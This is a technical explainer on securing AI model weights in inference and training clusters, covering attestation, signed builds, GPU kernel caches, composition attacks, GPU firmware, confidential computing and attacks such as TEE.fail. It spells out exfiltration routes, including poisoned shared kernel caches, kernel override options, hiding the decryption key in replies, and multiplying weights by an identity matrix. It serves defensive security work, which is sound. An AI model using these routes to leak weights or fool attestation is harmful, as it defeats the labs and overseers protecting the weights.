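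Each user's phone or computer runs the check itself, in effect acting as its own key service, so an intruder in Apple's data centre can't gain access by editing one central list. Apple still writes the software for both the devices and the servers, so users depend on the public log and outside researchers to expose a malicious release. A lab can't spread the decision about its weights across so many devices, but it can apply the same principle by giving the check to machines that the cluster's administrators don't control.

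When Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, it had to trust other companies' chips. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who steals one vendor's attestation key can't fake the whole report. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

### Approved malicious code next to the weights

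Rebuilding doesn't detect the poisoned dependency in image `c48d`, so the image's measurement goes on the approved list and the key service sends $K$ to the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" because malicious code added during a build runs where the weights are unencrypted.

The trusted environment now prevents the lab's own administrators from reading the malicious server's memory or attaching a debugger to it. They can still watch its network traffic, but the server may encrypt what it sends.

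A limit on outbound bandwidth can make it impractical to send out a terabyte of weights. Anthropic has considered adding one at the loader, but a malicious loader could ignore it, so the lab also needs a limit in separate equipment.

Bandwidth limits don't protect the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long, about 30 billion times smaller than the weights. A malicious server could hide the key in a single reply, and an attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the lab can store encrypted weights with less protection than the trusted environment has. That is reasonable while the key is safe, but it makes this attack much easier.

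The lab can defend against this by keeping $K$ away from the inference server. A small separate program, or the accelerator itself, can hold the key and pass on only the decrypted weights. Apple does something similar in Google's data centres, where it keeps attested keys in a separate virtual machine that outside input can't reach. Thiergart and colleagues propose storing such keys in a dedicated accelerator component that the host can't read. A malicious inference server would then have to send out the weights themselves, so the bandwidth limit would apply again. Using a different key for each cluster's copy also helps, because a key leaked from one cluster can't decrypt a copy stolen from another.

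An attacker might also take over an honest server after it has received the key, by sending a request that exploits a bug. The measurement wouldn't change, because it covers the files the machine loaded, not what has happened in memory since. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation, which could catch a machine that restarts with different software but would probably miss code that exists only in memory. Apple regularly restarts its shared inference software in Google's data centres, which limits how long injected code can survive. Restarting doesn't help against `c48d`, because the malicious code is part of the approved image and loads again each time.

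## Drivers, libraries and compiled GPU kernels

An inference server's measurement covers the files loaded at startup, so it can't cover code that the server compiles later. Most work on an accelerator happens in GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. (They are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) A server often compiles some of its GPU kernels after startup, using compilers and a driver that the lab may be unable to inspect.

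### The layers below a training script

A training script calls a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX. The framework leaves most of the arithmetic to mathematics libraries and uses a communication library to exchange results between accelerators. A compiler produces GPU kernels for operations that the libraries don't handle well. The driver then loads the kernels onto the accelerator and starts them.

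In this table, "open" means a lab can read the source and rebuild the software. "Closed" means the lab can only use a signature or hash to check that it has the file the vendor published.

| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD (ROCm) | Google TPU, as an outside lab sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX: open | PyTorch, JAX: open | JAX: open |
| Communication | NCCL: open | RCCL: open | Inside `libtpu`: closed |
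| Mathematics | cuBLAS, cuDNN: closed | rocBLAS, MIOpen: open | The compiler generates most of it |
| Compiler | Triton and LLVM: open; `ptxas`: closed | Triton and LLVM: open | XLA: open, except for its TPU part in `libtpu` |
| Driver | The part in the operating-system kernel: open; the rest: closed | Open | Mostly inside `libtpu`: closed |

NVIDIA's closed-source cuBLAS library multiplies the decrypted weights, and its closed-source assembler, `ptxas`, turns nearly every GPU kernel into machine code, including those whose source is open. The last form a lab can easily read before that step is PTX, an assembly-like language that *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) calls the lowest-level public language for NVIDIA's GPUs. A lab could replace some of cuBLAS with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open collection of matrix routines, but `ptxas` would still assemble the result.

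A lab with AMD accelerators can rebuild almost everything above the firmware from source. If it installs AMD's ready-made packages instead, it trusts AMD's build machines just as it would trust NVIDIA's. Google can read the source code of `libtpu`, the closed library for TPUs, but other labs that rent the chips can't.

Most container checks also miss the driver. GPU kernels are in the container image with PyTorch, but the driver is on the host machine. Red Hat (2026) points out that Kubernetes admission policies and image scanners check only the container. A lab with a strict image policy could still miss an altered driver, so the key service has to check the driver's measurement too.

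### What the 48-project count includes

Cesarano and Monperrus measured a stack of 48 open-source projects, which gives a sense of how much code a lab would have to read. They asked a language model to suggest projects for each role in an AI system, from data collection to serving, and kept those with documented production use. They then used package managers to list each project's dependencies.

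The stack has roughly 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million are in the projects themselves. Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of those. The remaining lines, nearly four times as many as the projects contain, are in the 11,508 packages they depend on, which a lab doesn't choose itself.

No single server runs all of this, so the total overstates what one inference image contains. But the count leaves out the GPU drivers that programs load at run time, and it includes only the direct dependencies of C and C++ projects. Those omissions matter a lot because the driver and the compiled libraries have the most direct access to the weights.

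### Compilation after admission

Triton is an open-source language for writing GPU kernels in a form of Python. It compiles each kernel the first time a program calls that kernel. According to *InCoder-32B* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular inference servers, use this same path. Some other libraries compile kernels on import.

PyTorch's `torch.compile` records the operations that a piece of Python code performs and generates new Triton kernels to run them faster. Each compiled version comes with guards, which are conditions on the input, such as a weight tensor having at most 4,096 elements (Liu, Liu and colleagues, *TRIDENT*, 2026). If a later input fails the guards of every stored version, PyTorch compiles another one. A server that has run for weeks can therefore produce new machine code because one user sent a request of an unusual length. XLA, the compiler behind JAX, also normally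 compiles when a program first runs.

#### One kernel, from Python to machine code

Suppose the inference server `9f3a` contains a short Triton function that adds two lists of numbers in blocks of 1,024. When the server first calls it on an NVIDIA GPU, Triton and the tools it uses produce these files:

| File | What it contains | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| `.ttir` | The operations on whole blocks | Triton |
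| `.ttgir` | How the GPU's threads divide each block | Triton |
| `.llir` | Simple instructions in LLVM's general-purpose format | Triton |
| `.ptx` | NVIDIA's assembly-like language | LLVM |
| `.cubin` | Machine code for one type of GPU | `ptxas` |

The driver loads the `.cubin` file into the accelerator and runs it. For AMD GPUs, LLVM produces the final machine code, so every step uses open software.

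NVIDIA's driver also contains a compiler. If a program includes PTX but no machine code for the installed GPU, the driver compiles the PTX when it loads the program. In that case, a driver update can change the machine code even if the container image stays the same.

The signature on `9f3a` covers the Python function and Triton, but not the `.cubin` file. Each machine in the cluster is in effect a build machine, and its output has no provenance attestation, log entry or independent rebuild.

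A malicious GPU kernel can read the decrypted weights in its process's part of the accelerator's memory and change the results of calculations. It usually can't open a network connection, but it can leak the weights by hiding pieces of them in the server's replies.

### Caches that nobody checks

Compiling is slow, so Triton saves the files above and reuses them. It finds them using a key, which Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) describes as a hash of everything that went into the compilation:

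$$\text{key} = H(\text{Triton version}, \text{source}, \text{GPU type}, \text{options}, \text{environment variables})$$

Triton's cache key changes when a function is edited, so the edited function doesn't load an old kernel. But the key doesn't cover the compiled machine code, so if an intruder replaces the `.cubin` file, Triton loads the replacement.

Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) confirms that Triton loads cached code "without any additional checks". It warns of crashes and corruption but says the potential for outright exploitation is unclear. That seems too cautious, because anyone who replaces the machine code controls what the accelerator runs.

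If only one container can write to a cache, an intruder must already be inside that container to poison it, so doing so gains them little. A shared cache is much more dangerous. PyTorch lets the machines in a cluster share compiled code through Redis, a networked database, and SGLang's documentation suggests running the model once and copying the cache folder to other machines. If a research job can write to the cache that a production server reads, an intruder with a researcher's account can run code on the server that holds the production weights. The TanStack attacker used a similar route.

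An attacker may be able to replace a kernel without touching the cache, because the debugging option `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` makes Triton take a kernel's intermediate code or PTX from a separate directory. The lab's admission policy should reject any production job that sets this option.

### Automatic tuning

A calculation can be divided among a GPU's threads in many ways, and the fastest depends on the chip and the input size. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that Triton kernels don't perform equally well on every GPU platform without adjustment. Triton can therefore compile several versions of a kernel, time each one and keep the fastest. `torch.compile` does this too, and PyTorch saves the results for reuse.

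Suppose two versions of a kernel take 101 and 102 microseconds on one machine. On an identical machine, a little timing noise makes the other version look faster, so the two machines run different machine code even though neither has been tampered with. The two versions may also add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a result. A lab that compared the caches on its machines to look for tampering would find many such mismatches.

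Kernels written by AI vary even more. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX. They ran the same convolution task five times, and the best programs ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's own output. A lab can't verify such a kernel by generating it again, so it should treat the PTX as source code by generating it once, reviewing it and pinning it.

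Costa and colleagues also tested each kernel on random inputs chosen to provoke numerical errors. These tests help catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch a backdoor that reacts to one particular input.

### Settling the machine code before deployment

The most direct remedy is to compile the GPU kernels in the release build and include them in the signed image. The signature, the log entry and the server's measurement would then cover them. The lab should also make the cache directory read-only and remove the compiler from the production image. Because the driver may still compile PTX, the lab should include machine code for each type of GPU it owns and turn off the driver's compiler.

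The lab has to decide in advance which input sizes to support. A server can pad a request of 1,900 tokens (pieces of text) to 2,048 and use the kernel for that size, though the padding wastes some computation. If no compiled kernel fits, the server should use a slower general-purpose kernel instead of compiling a new one.

Compiling ahead of time can also make servers start faster:

- Red Hat measured start-up about 30% faster with a Triton cache already in place.
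- Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, cut the start-up time of one image model from about 120 seconds to 60, and another from 400 to 150, by keeping compiled code.
- In *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile*, a user reported waiting more than 15 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model to compile each time.

So a lab that wants fast restarts already has a reason to save its compiled kernels. Giving up `torch.compile` instead can slow models down. Replicate found that one model ran over 30% faster with it. For one very short kernel, though, Liu and colleagues found that adding `torch.compile` cut the speed to 0.43 times the original because of the extra work on the host processor. Even without `torch.compile`, Triton still compiles handwritten kernels.

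#### Signing the cache

A lab that keeps compiled kernels separate from the server's image can sign them separately. Red Hat (2026) introduced Model Cache Vault, an experimental tool that packs a kernel cache into its own container image, which the lab can sign and verify with Sigstore's Cosign. A related project, GKM, distributes these images on Kubernetes and can have the cluster check their signatures.

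Lee, an engineer at Red Hat, describes a system that captures the kernels compiled during a server's first start, signs them and distributes them to later servers. In tests, it made new vLLM servers ready 30–70% sooner. But if an intruder controls the machine where that first start happens, the system will sign and distribute the intruder's kernels. A lab should create the kernel cache on its release builder and have rebuilders check it.

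The signature also doesn't protect the package's files once a machine has unpacked them. If other jobs can write to the storage that holds these files, someone can replace them. The server should therefore hash each `.cubin` file and compare the hash with a signed list immediately before giving the file to the driver. Hashing 500 megabytes of kernels at a gigabyte per second takes half a second.

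Triton normally keeps the PTX next to the machine code, so an auditor can also run the same version of `ptxas` on the PTX and check whether it produces the same `.cubin` file. This would expose an intruder who changed only the machine code. To catch one who changed both, the auditor has to recompile from the Python source. Triton's option to keep only the final binaries saves up to about 77% of the space but discards the PTX that the quicker check needs.

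#### Fixed choices and pinned tools

Rebuilders can compare kernels only if their builds use the same tuning choices. A lab can run the tuning once on a test machine, record the fastest settings in the source repository and have the release build compile only those. A wrong setting then slows the server but doesn't make the build irreproducible. The lab has to tune again when it buys a new type of GPU or substantially changes the model, and some kernels will run slightly below their best speed between tunings.

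The build should also be hermetic, meaning it uses only pinned inputs and can't reach the network or pick up tools from the machine it runs on. For GPU code, those inputs include `ptxas`, the mathematics libraries and the base image, which is easy to forget. Cesarano and Monperrus note that training and serving often share one of NVIDIA's prebuilt images, so a single update can change both.

A hermetic build won't reveal a backdoor in `ptxas`. A lab can't use diverse double-compiling to look for one either, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the assembler's source code.

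#### Comparing vendor files between customers

Labs and cloud providers could compare the hashes of the closed-source drivers and libraries they receive. If one lab's copy of a driver differs from everyone else's for the same version, someone may have given that lab a doctored file. The comparison takes little effort, and a public log of the vendor's releases would make it easier.

Comparing a vendor's file with other customers' copies doesn't help if an attacker compromises the vendor's build and every customer gets the same malicious file, as SolarWinds' customers did. Large customers may also receive builds that no other customer has, which leaves them nothing to compare. For those builds, a lab could ask the vendor to build the file twice on separate systems, or to let an auditor rebuild it at the vendor's premises. A vendor has some chance of agreeing to this for a customer that buys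 many accelerators.

### The SL5 demand for signed operators

The strictest published rule for this layer is control SI-7(15) in the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It would require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to verify a signature on all code before running it, including operator binaries, the compiled GPU kernels that carry out a model's individual operations.

The requirement that kernels be signed is hard to reconcile with compilation at run time, because a newly compiled kernel has no signature. The server could sign it with its own key, but an intruder on that machine could then get malicious kernels signed too. In practice, the requirement pushes a lab towards compiling everything ahead of time. Under it, somebody also has to approve the kernels inside closed libraries such as cuBLAS without having read their source.

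Commercial accelerators don't fully meet the requirement yet. According to Thiergart and colleagues, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted environment in the host's processor and isn't controlled by the accelerator itself.

#### Harmless operations in a harmful order

Even if every operation has a valid signature, an intruder who controls the host can choose which ones to run. Suppose the lab has approved a kernel that multiplies matrices and another that copies results back to the host. The intruder multiplies a weight matrix $W$ by the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

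$$W I = W$$

The intruder then copies the "result" to the host. This takes the weights off the accelerator, even though both kernels are unaltered and have valid signatures. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators lack a mechanism to prevent it. They suggest two approaches.

#### Verified task sequences

In the first approach, the accelerator's firmware checks the whole list of operations before it decrypts the weights. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for such a system on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. *GUARDAIN*, also by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a later version in more detail.

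It uses message authentication codes, short tags that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. The model's owner shares the key $K_M$ with the accelerator, and the owner of the input data shares $K_D$. In a lab, both could be the same trusted service. For a model with three operators, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, it works like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operators. It computes a tag for each operator, $b_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M, B_i)$, and one for the sequence, $b = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M, b_1 \| b_2 \| b_3)$, where $\|$ means joining the tags end to end.
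2. The untrusted host copies the encrypted files into the accelerator's memory, queues the tasks and reports where each operator starts, for example at addresses 10, 20 and 30.
3. The data's owner computes one tag for the list of addresses and another for $b$, both with $K_D$.
4. When the host asks to run the model, the firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory and to the queue.
5. The firmware reads the addresses from the queue and checks them against the first tag.
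6. It decrypts the operators, checks each one's tag, recomputes $b$ and checks it against the second tag.
7. Only then does it decrypt the weights and run the tasks.

If the host adds an extra copy operation, the list might become 10, 20, 10, 30, and step 5 fails. If the host puts a different program at address 20, step 6 fails. The identity-matrix trick doesn't work either, because the approved sequence runs the model's later operations before it returns anything.

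As described, the tags cover the operators' addresses but not the addresses of the data they use. A separate rule stops the host from declaring an output area that overlaps the weights. A lab building on this design should probably have the firmware check the data addresses too, so that the host can't point an approved copy operation at the weights.

The measured overhead is low. Inference with several Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters generally took less than 0.1% longer. A much smaller model slowed by up to 16% on short inputs because it had so little other computation to do. Its loading time also rose by 50–71%, though this added only about 0.17 seconds. Training a small language model took 0.16% longer.

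The prototype works on a single chip, but a frontier model needs many. To divide a calculation between chips, the system would have to encrypt the data that passes between them. Dhar and colleagues measured a peak encryption speed of 6.1 gigabytes per second on the chip's general-purpose cores, about a tenth of what the link between chips can carry. They conclude that encrypting this traffic would need dedicated hardware.

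The design also needs the full list of tasks in advance. For training, Dhar and colleagues compile the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update into one fixed graph. That suits a long, stable training run better than an experiment that changes every hour. Huawei's researchers could modify the firmware of their company's own chip, but a lab that buys accelerators has to persuade the vendor to do it.

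#### Checked fused kernels

The second approach, which doesn't need the vendor, is for the lab to allow only a small set of fused kernels and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. A fused kernel combines several operations into one program, so the intermediate results never become separate inputs and outputs that the host can redirect. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this approach may make the lab's software more complicated.

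Checking the kernels is the harder part. Volta, the tool introduced in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, can prove that two PTX programs compute the same mathematical result. Costa and colleagues measured how much speed a lab would lose by accepting only kernels that the original Volta can check. These are the results on NVIDIA's B200, relative to Triton:

| Kernel | Formally checked | Tested on random inputs only |
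|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple activation function | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix times matrix | 0.24× | 1.03× |
| FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel | 0.78× | 1.37× |
| Convolution | 0.77× | 1.35× |

Volta didn't support many of the instructions that make recent GPUs fast, and no large lab would accept matrix multiplication at a quarter of the speed, so Costa and colleagues added them. The extended version could verify the fast, unrestricted programs for ten of their twelve common kernels and six of ten from recent research. It still can't handle kernels in which threads update the same memory location, or in which the instructions that run depend on the input. The code that users have to trust also grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in how any new instruction is modelled could make Volta approve a wrong program.

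Volta also addresses a different question from the one in the SL5 Standard. A kernel that copies memory as intended passes an equivalence check, but it is what an intruder needs for a composition attack. A lab would still have to show which memory each approved kernel can read and where its output can go.

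## Firmware and hardware attestation on accelerators

An accelerator's firmware controls which code may run on the chip and which parts of its memory the rest of the server can read. An attacker who replaces the firmware can therefore bypass every check on GPU kernels.

When a server starts with secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. Measured boot records a hash of each stage for a key service to check. Secure boot accepts anything the manufacturer has ever signed, including a two-year-old release with a known flaw, unless the chip also blocks old versions. Measured boot doesn't block that release either, but it lets a key service withhold the key to the weights from a chip that is running it.

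### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The sequence is roughly:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
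2. When the chip powers on, code that is permanently part of the silicon checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and starts it.
3. The driver sends the GPU more firmware, from files that come with the driver. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each file before running it.
4. The GPU combines its fused secret $s$ with measurements $m$ of certain firmware to get an attestation key, $k = \mathrm{KDF}(s, m)$, where KDF is a function for deriving keys. If that firmware changes, so does the key.
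5. When a verifier asks for a report, the GPU lists 64 measurements and signs them with $k$.

The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root because a malicious driver could supply a false one. It then compares the measurements with a list of reference values and fails the GPU if any of them don't match.

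### Firmware outside the GPU's report

A GPU server contains several smaller computers, each with its own firmware. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own network connection and lets technicians control the server remotely.

| Processor | What malicious firmware there could do | In the GPU's report? | Other evidence a lab can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Read the decrypted weights | Yes | |
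| CPU | Read the inference server's memory | No | A separate report from the CPU's trusted environment |
| Switch between GPUs | Copy or alter data that GPUs exchange | No | Separate attestation, on some generations |
| Network card | Copy or alter data leaving the server | No | The card's own attestation, on recent models |
| BMC | Cut the power, install other firmware, operate the server remotely | No | Depends on the server's maker |

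NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the company's verification service, which checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. This check does not cover the network card or the BMC. Network cards from the ConnectX-7 onward can produce their own reports, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but a lab has to request and verify them separately.

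Attestation should probably cover the firmware on network cards. NVIDIA's newer ConnectX-9 card can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different servers, which NVIDIA presents as a security feature. But the card receives the data unencrypted, so malicious firmware on it could copy pieces of the model as they pass through.

According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the GPU's driver directly, and the reference values labelled "driver" cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. A developer in the thread had assumed the values were hashes of the driver itself, but then loaded a modified driver and found that the GPU still passed. The driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could read the weights without causing the GPU to fail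 attestation. A lab therefore has to include the driver in the virtual machine's measured image, which the CPU's report covers.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory. The driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. The driver and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer.

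Each later generation extends the protection to more of the system:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

The Hopper and Blackwell entries come from the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), and the Rubin entry comes from VentureBeat. On Hopper, NVIDIA left traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, but it does attest the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic, but suggests that the equipment to decode it would be hard to find. That difficulty offers some protection against a thief, but much less against a government.

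Hopper also leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which credits Blackwell with adding memory encryption.

#### What outside researchers could check

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by trying to read 16 megabytes of its control registers from the host. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned data. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, but 1,042 fields were still readable, and NVIDIA doesn't document what all of them do.

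The researchers also found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their commands but not all of the surrounding bookkeeping data. An attacker on the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands without being able to read them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Model weights reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues marked the security of only this path as unknown, because they couldn't see enough of the code. They expect CUDA to encrypt the weights in transit, and they saw it fetch keys that would serve that purpose, but a lab would need NVIDIA's cooperation to be certain.

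#### Who vouches for the reference values

NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware, certifies the chip, and signs and hosts the reference values used to determine whether the firmware is acceptable.

Intel offers a combined check with two separate verifiers, its own for the CPU and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Intel accurately calls them independent, but each verifier checks only its own vendor's chip.

NVIDIA's service also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU, so a lab that uses it reveals some of its inventory. A lab can run the verifier locally instead. It would have to do so on the SL5 Standard's air-gapped network, and would need to carry in fresh reference values and revocation lists by hand.

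#### Dependence on the CPU

On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own trusted environment. The Vera Rubin rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs instead. Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can read whatever it sends to the GPU and reconfigure the GPU.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be a separate security domain that can deny the host access to its memory, whatever the host's privilege level. Accelerators would also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without trusting the host to verify their identities.

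### Overhead for inference and training

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
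| Inference with untuned software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown that confidential mode causes in untuned software comes from starting GPU kernels. Each start takes about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with about 3.5 normally, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that starts about 181 kernels per step. When the program started them one at a time, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When it recorded the whole sequence once and submitted it as a single unit, the ratio fell to 1.04.

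In NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300, throughput was 1% to 7.5% below normal, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is closer to the best case than to the typical one.

Each GPU can load weights at only about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single processor core handles its encryption. Eight GPUs loading in parallel at that speed take about 13 seconds to load a terabyte, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for days. Blackwell should eventually be able to encrypt the connection in hardware, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used software encryption and that Linux gained its first support for hardware encryption only in February 2026.

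For inference, a slowdown of a few percent is worth accepting to keep administrators away from the weights. Training is harder to judge. A 10–13% slowdown would add roughly 10 to 13 days to a 90-day run, nearly all because GPUs spend so much time exchanging encrypted data. But Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and didn't measure traffic between servers. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, so the actual slowdown could be quite different.

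Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and makes its usual timers unreliable, to stop attackers from learning about a workload from its timing. This can cause software that tunes kernels automatically to choose poor settings, which is another reason to choose the settings on a test machine beforehand.

### AMD accelerators and TPUs

In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's protected accelerator environment as the only one coming into large-scale use. Much less is public about the alternatives.

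AMD documents the protections in its CPUs far more fully than those in its accelerators. Its SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and measurements before giving the device direct access to the machine's private memory. The device could be a GPU if it supports the same protocols. A lab planning to buy AMD accelerators should ask which firmware the attestation report covers, who signs the reference values, and whether the links between GPUs are encrypted.

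Google designs its TPUs and their servers, and uses its own security chip, Titan, to check server firmware at boot. It has put TPUs in attested environments for Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025 to run models on its users' personal data. That suggests the hardware can support attestation, but an outside lab renting TPUs depends on Google for nearly everything below the lab's own software.

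### The manufacturer's key

A lab might require three of five signers and two independent rebuilds before any inference server starts. These requirements don't apply to the GPU's firmware, because the chip checks only for NVIDIA's signature. The SL5 Standard requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even when someone has full control of the host. This protects well against an intruder in the lab but not against one at the manufacturer.

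An intruder who stole only the firmware signing key could make a chip run malicious firmware, but attestation would fail because the firmware's measurement wouldn't match any reference value. If the intruder controlled NVIDIA's build machines instead, NVIDIA would sign the malicious firmware, as SolarWinds signed its compromised software updates, and publish the firmware's measurement as a reference value, so every check would pass.

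#### The certificates stolen in 2022

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published some of what it stole, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them because Microsoft exempted older certificates to keep old drivers working. Within days, malware signed with NVIDIA's certificates was circulating, including copies of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz.

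These certificates were for signing Windows software, so a thief could use them to make a malicious Windows program or driver look like NVIDIA's. The thief could not use them to sign GPU firmware, because a GPU checks firmware against keys in its own hardware, or to produce an attestation report, which requires a secret fused into each chip. They were also little use against a typical AI cluster, which runs Linux, because Linux doesn't rely on Windows certificates to verify drivers.

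There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ took NVIDIA's firmware keys, but the theft shows that a major chip maker can lose signing keys, and that a key can stay dangerous for years after it should have stopped working. A firmware key would be harder to replace than either of the stolen keys, because the chips that trust it are already in customers' racks. The manufacturer couldn't fix those chips with an update unless it had built in spare keys or a way to revoke a compromised one.

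### Attacks on attestation

#### TEE.fail

An attacker who can forge attestation reports doesn't need to alter any firmware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that the reports could be forged with equipment costing less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The attacker needs physical access to a server to place a small device between a memory module and its socket. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that the attacker must also control the server's operating system kernel. The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these patterns to recover a key that Intel uses to vouch for its processors, on a machine that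 Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign attestation reports for trusted environments that didn't exist.

Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. This let them pass the combined check while running an unprotected GPU workload, without having to break into the GPU.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position and told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change how existing processors encrypt memory. NVIDIA's position is more awkward because it relies on the CPU makers to protect against devices placed on memory connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed that protection as a goal of confidential computing two months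 before the attack became public.

Guards at a lab's data centre are not enough to protect it from TEE.fail, because the attacker can extract a key from a server they bought themselves, then use it to sign a false report and send that to the lab's key service. Chuang and colleagues suggest the best available defence, which is to accept reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure. A lab can record the identity of every CPU and GPU on delivery, and which ones share a server, so that its key service rejects any report that comes from an unknown processor or pairs a CPU with a GPU from another server. Someone who tampers with one of the lab's own servers could still succeed.

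#### Management controllers

Attackers have exploited flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs). In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, which many server makers use. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could bypass its login and take control of the server. Eclypsium's list of affected models included an HPE machine built for eight GPUs. AMI issued a fix the same month, but each server maker had to adapt it and each customer had to install it. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, making it the first BMC flaw listed.

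In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs prevent the BMC from accessing users' data and let it see only basic information about the card's health. An intruder who controls the BMC could still cut the power or try to install an older signed firmware version that has a known flaw. If that version is installed and the lab has removed it from its approved list, the GPU will fail attestation. On a server that isn't in confidential mode, controlling the BMC gives an intruder almost complete control of the machine. A lab should keep BMCs on a separate network that neither the build machines nor ordinary administrators can reach.

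### Adding the lab's own check

#### An approved list of firmware

A lab can't stop a GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but it can refuse to send that GPU the key that decrypts the model weights. The key service can keep its own list of accepted firmware measurements, which several people have to sign, instead of accepting every reference value that NVIDIA publishes. When NVIDIA releases an update, the lab tests it on machines without sensitive weights and waits before adding it to the list.

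This needs no new hardware, and it stops both firmware signed with a stolen key and any version prepared for a single victim. Like a minimum release age, the wait helps only if someone else spots a bad release first. Security fixes also need a faster route.

#### Caliptra and a second signature

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022. It measures a chip's firmware at startup and signs reports of the measurements. Anyone can read its circuit design and code, which is a big improvement on inferring how a chip works from patents, though an outsider still can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design.

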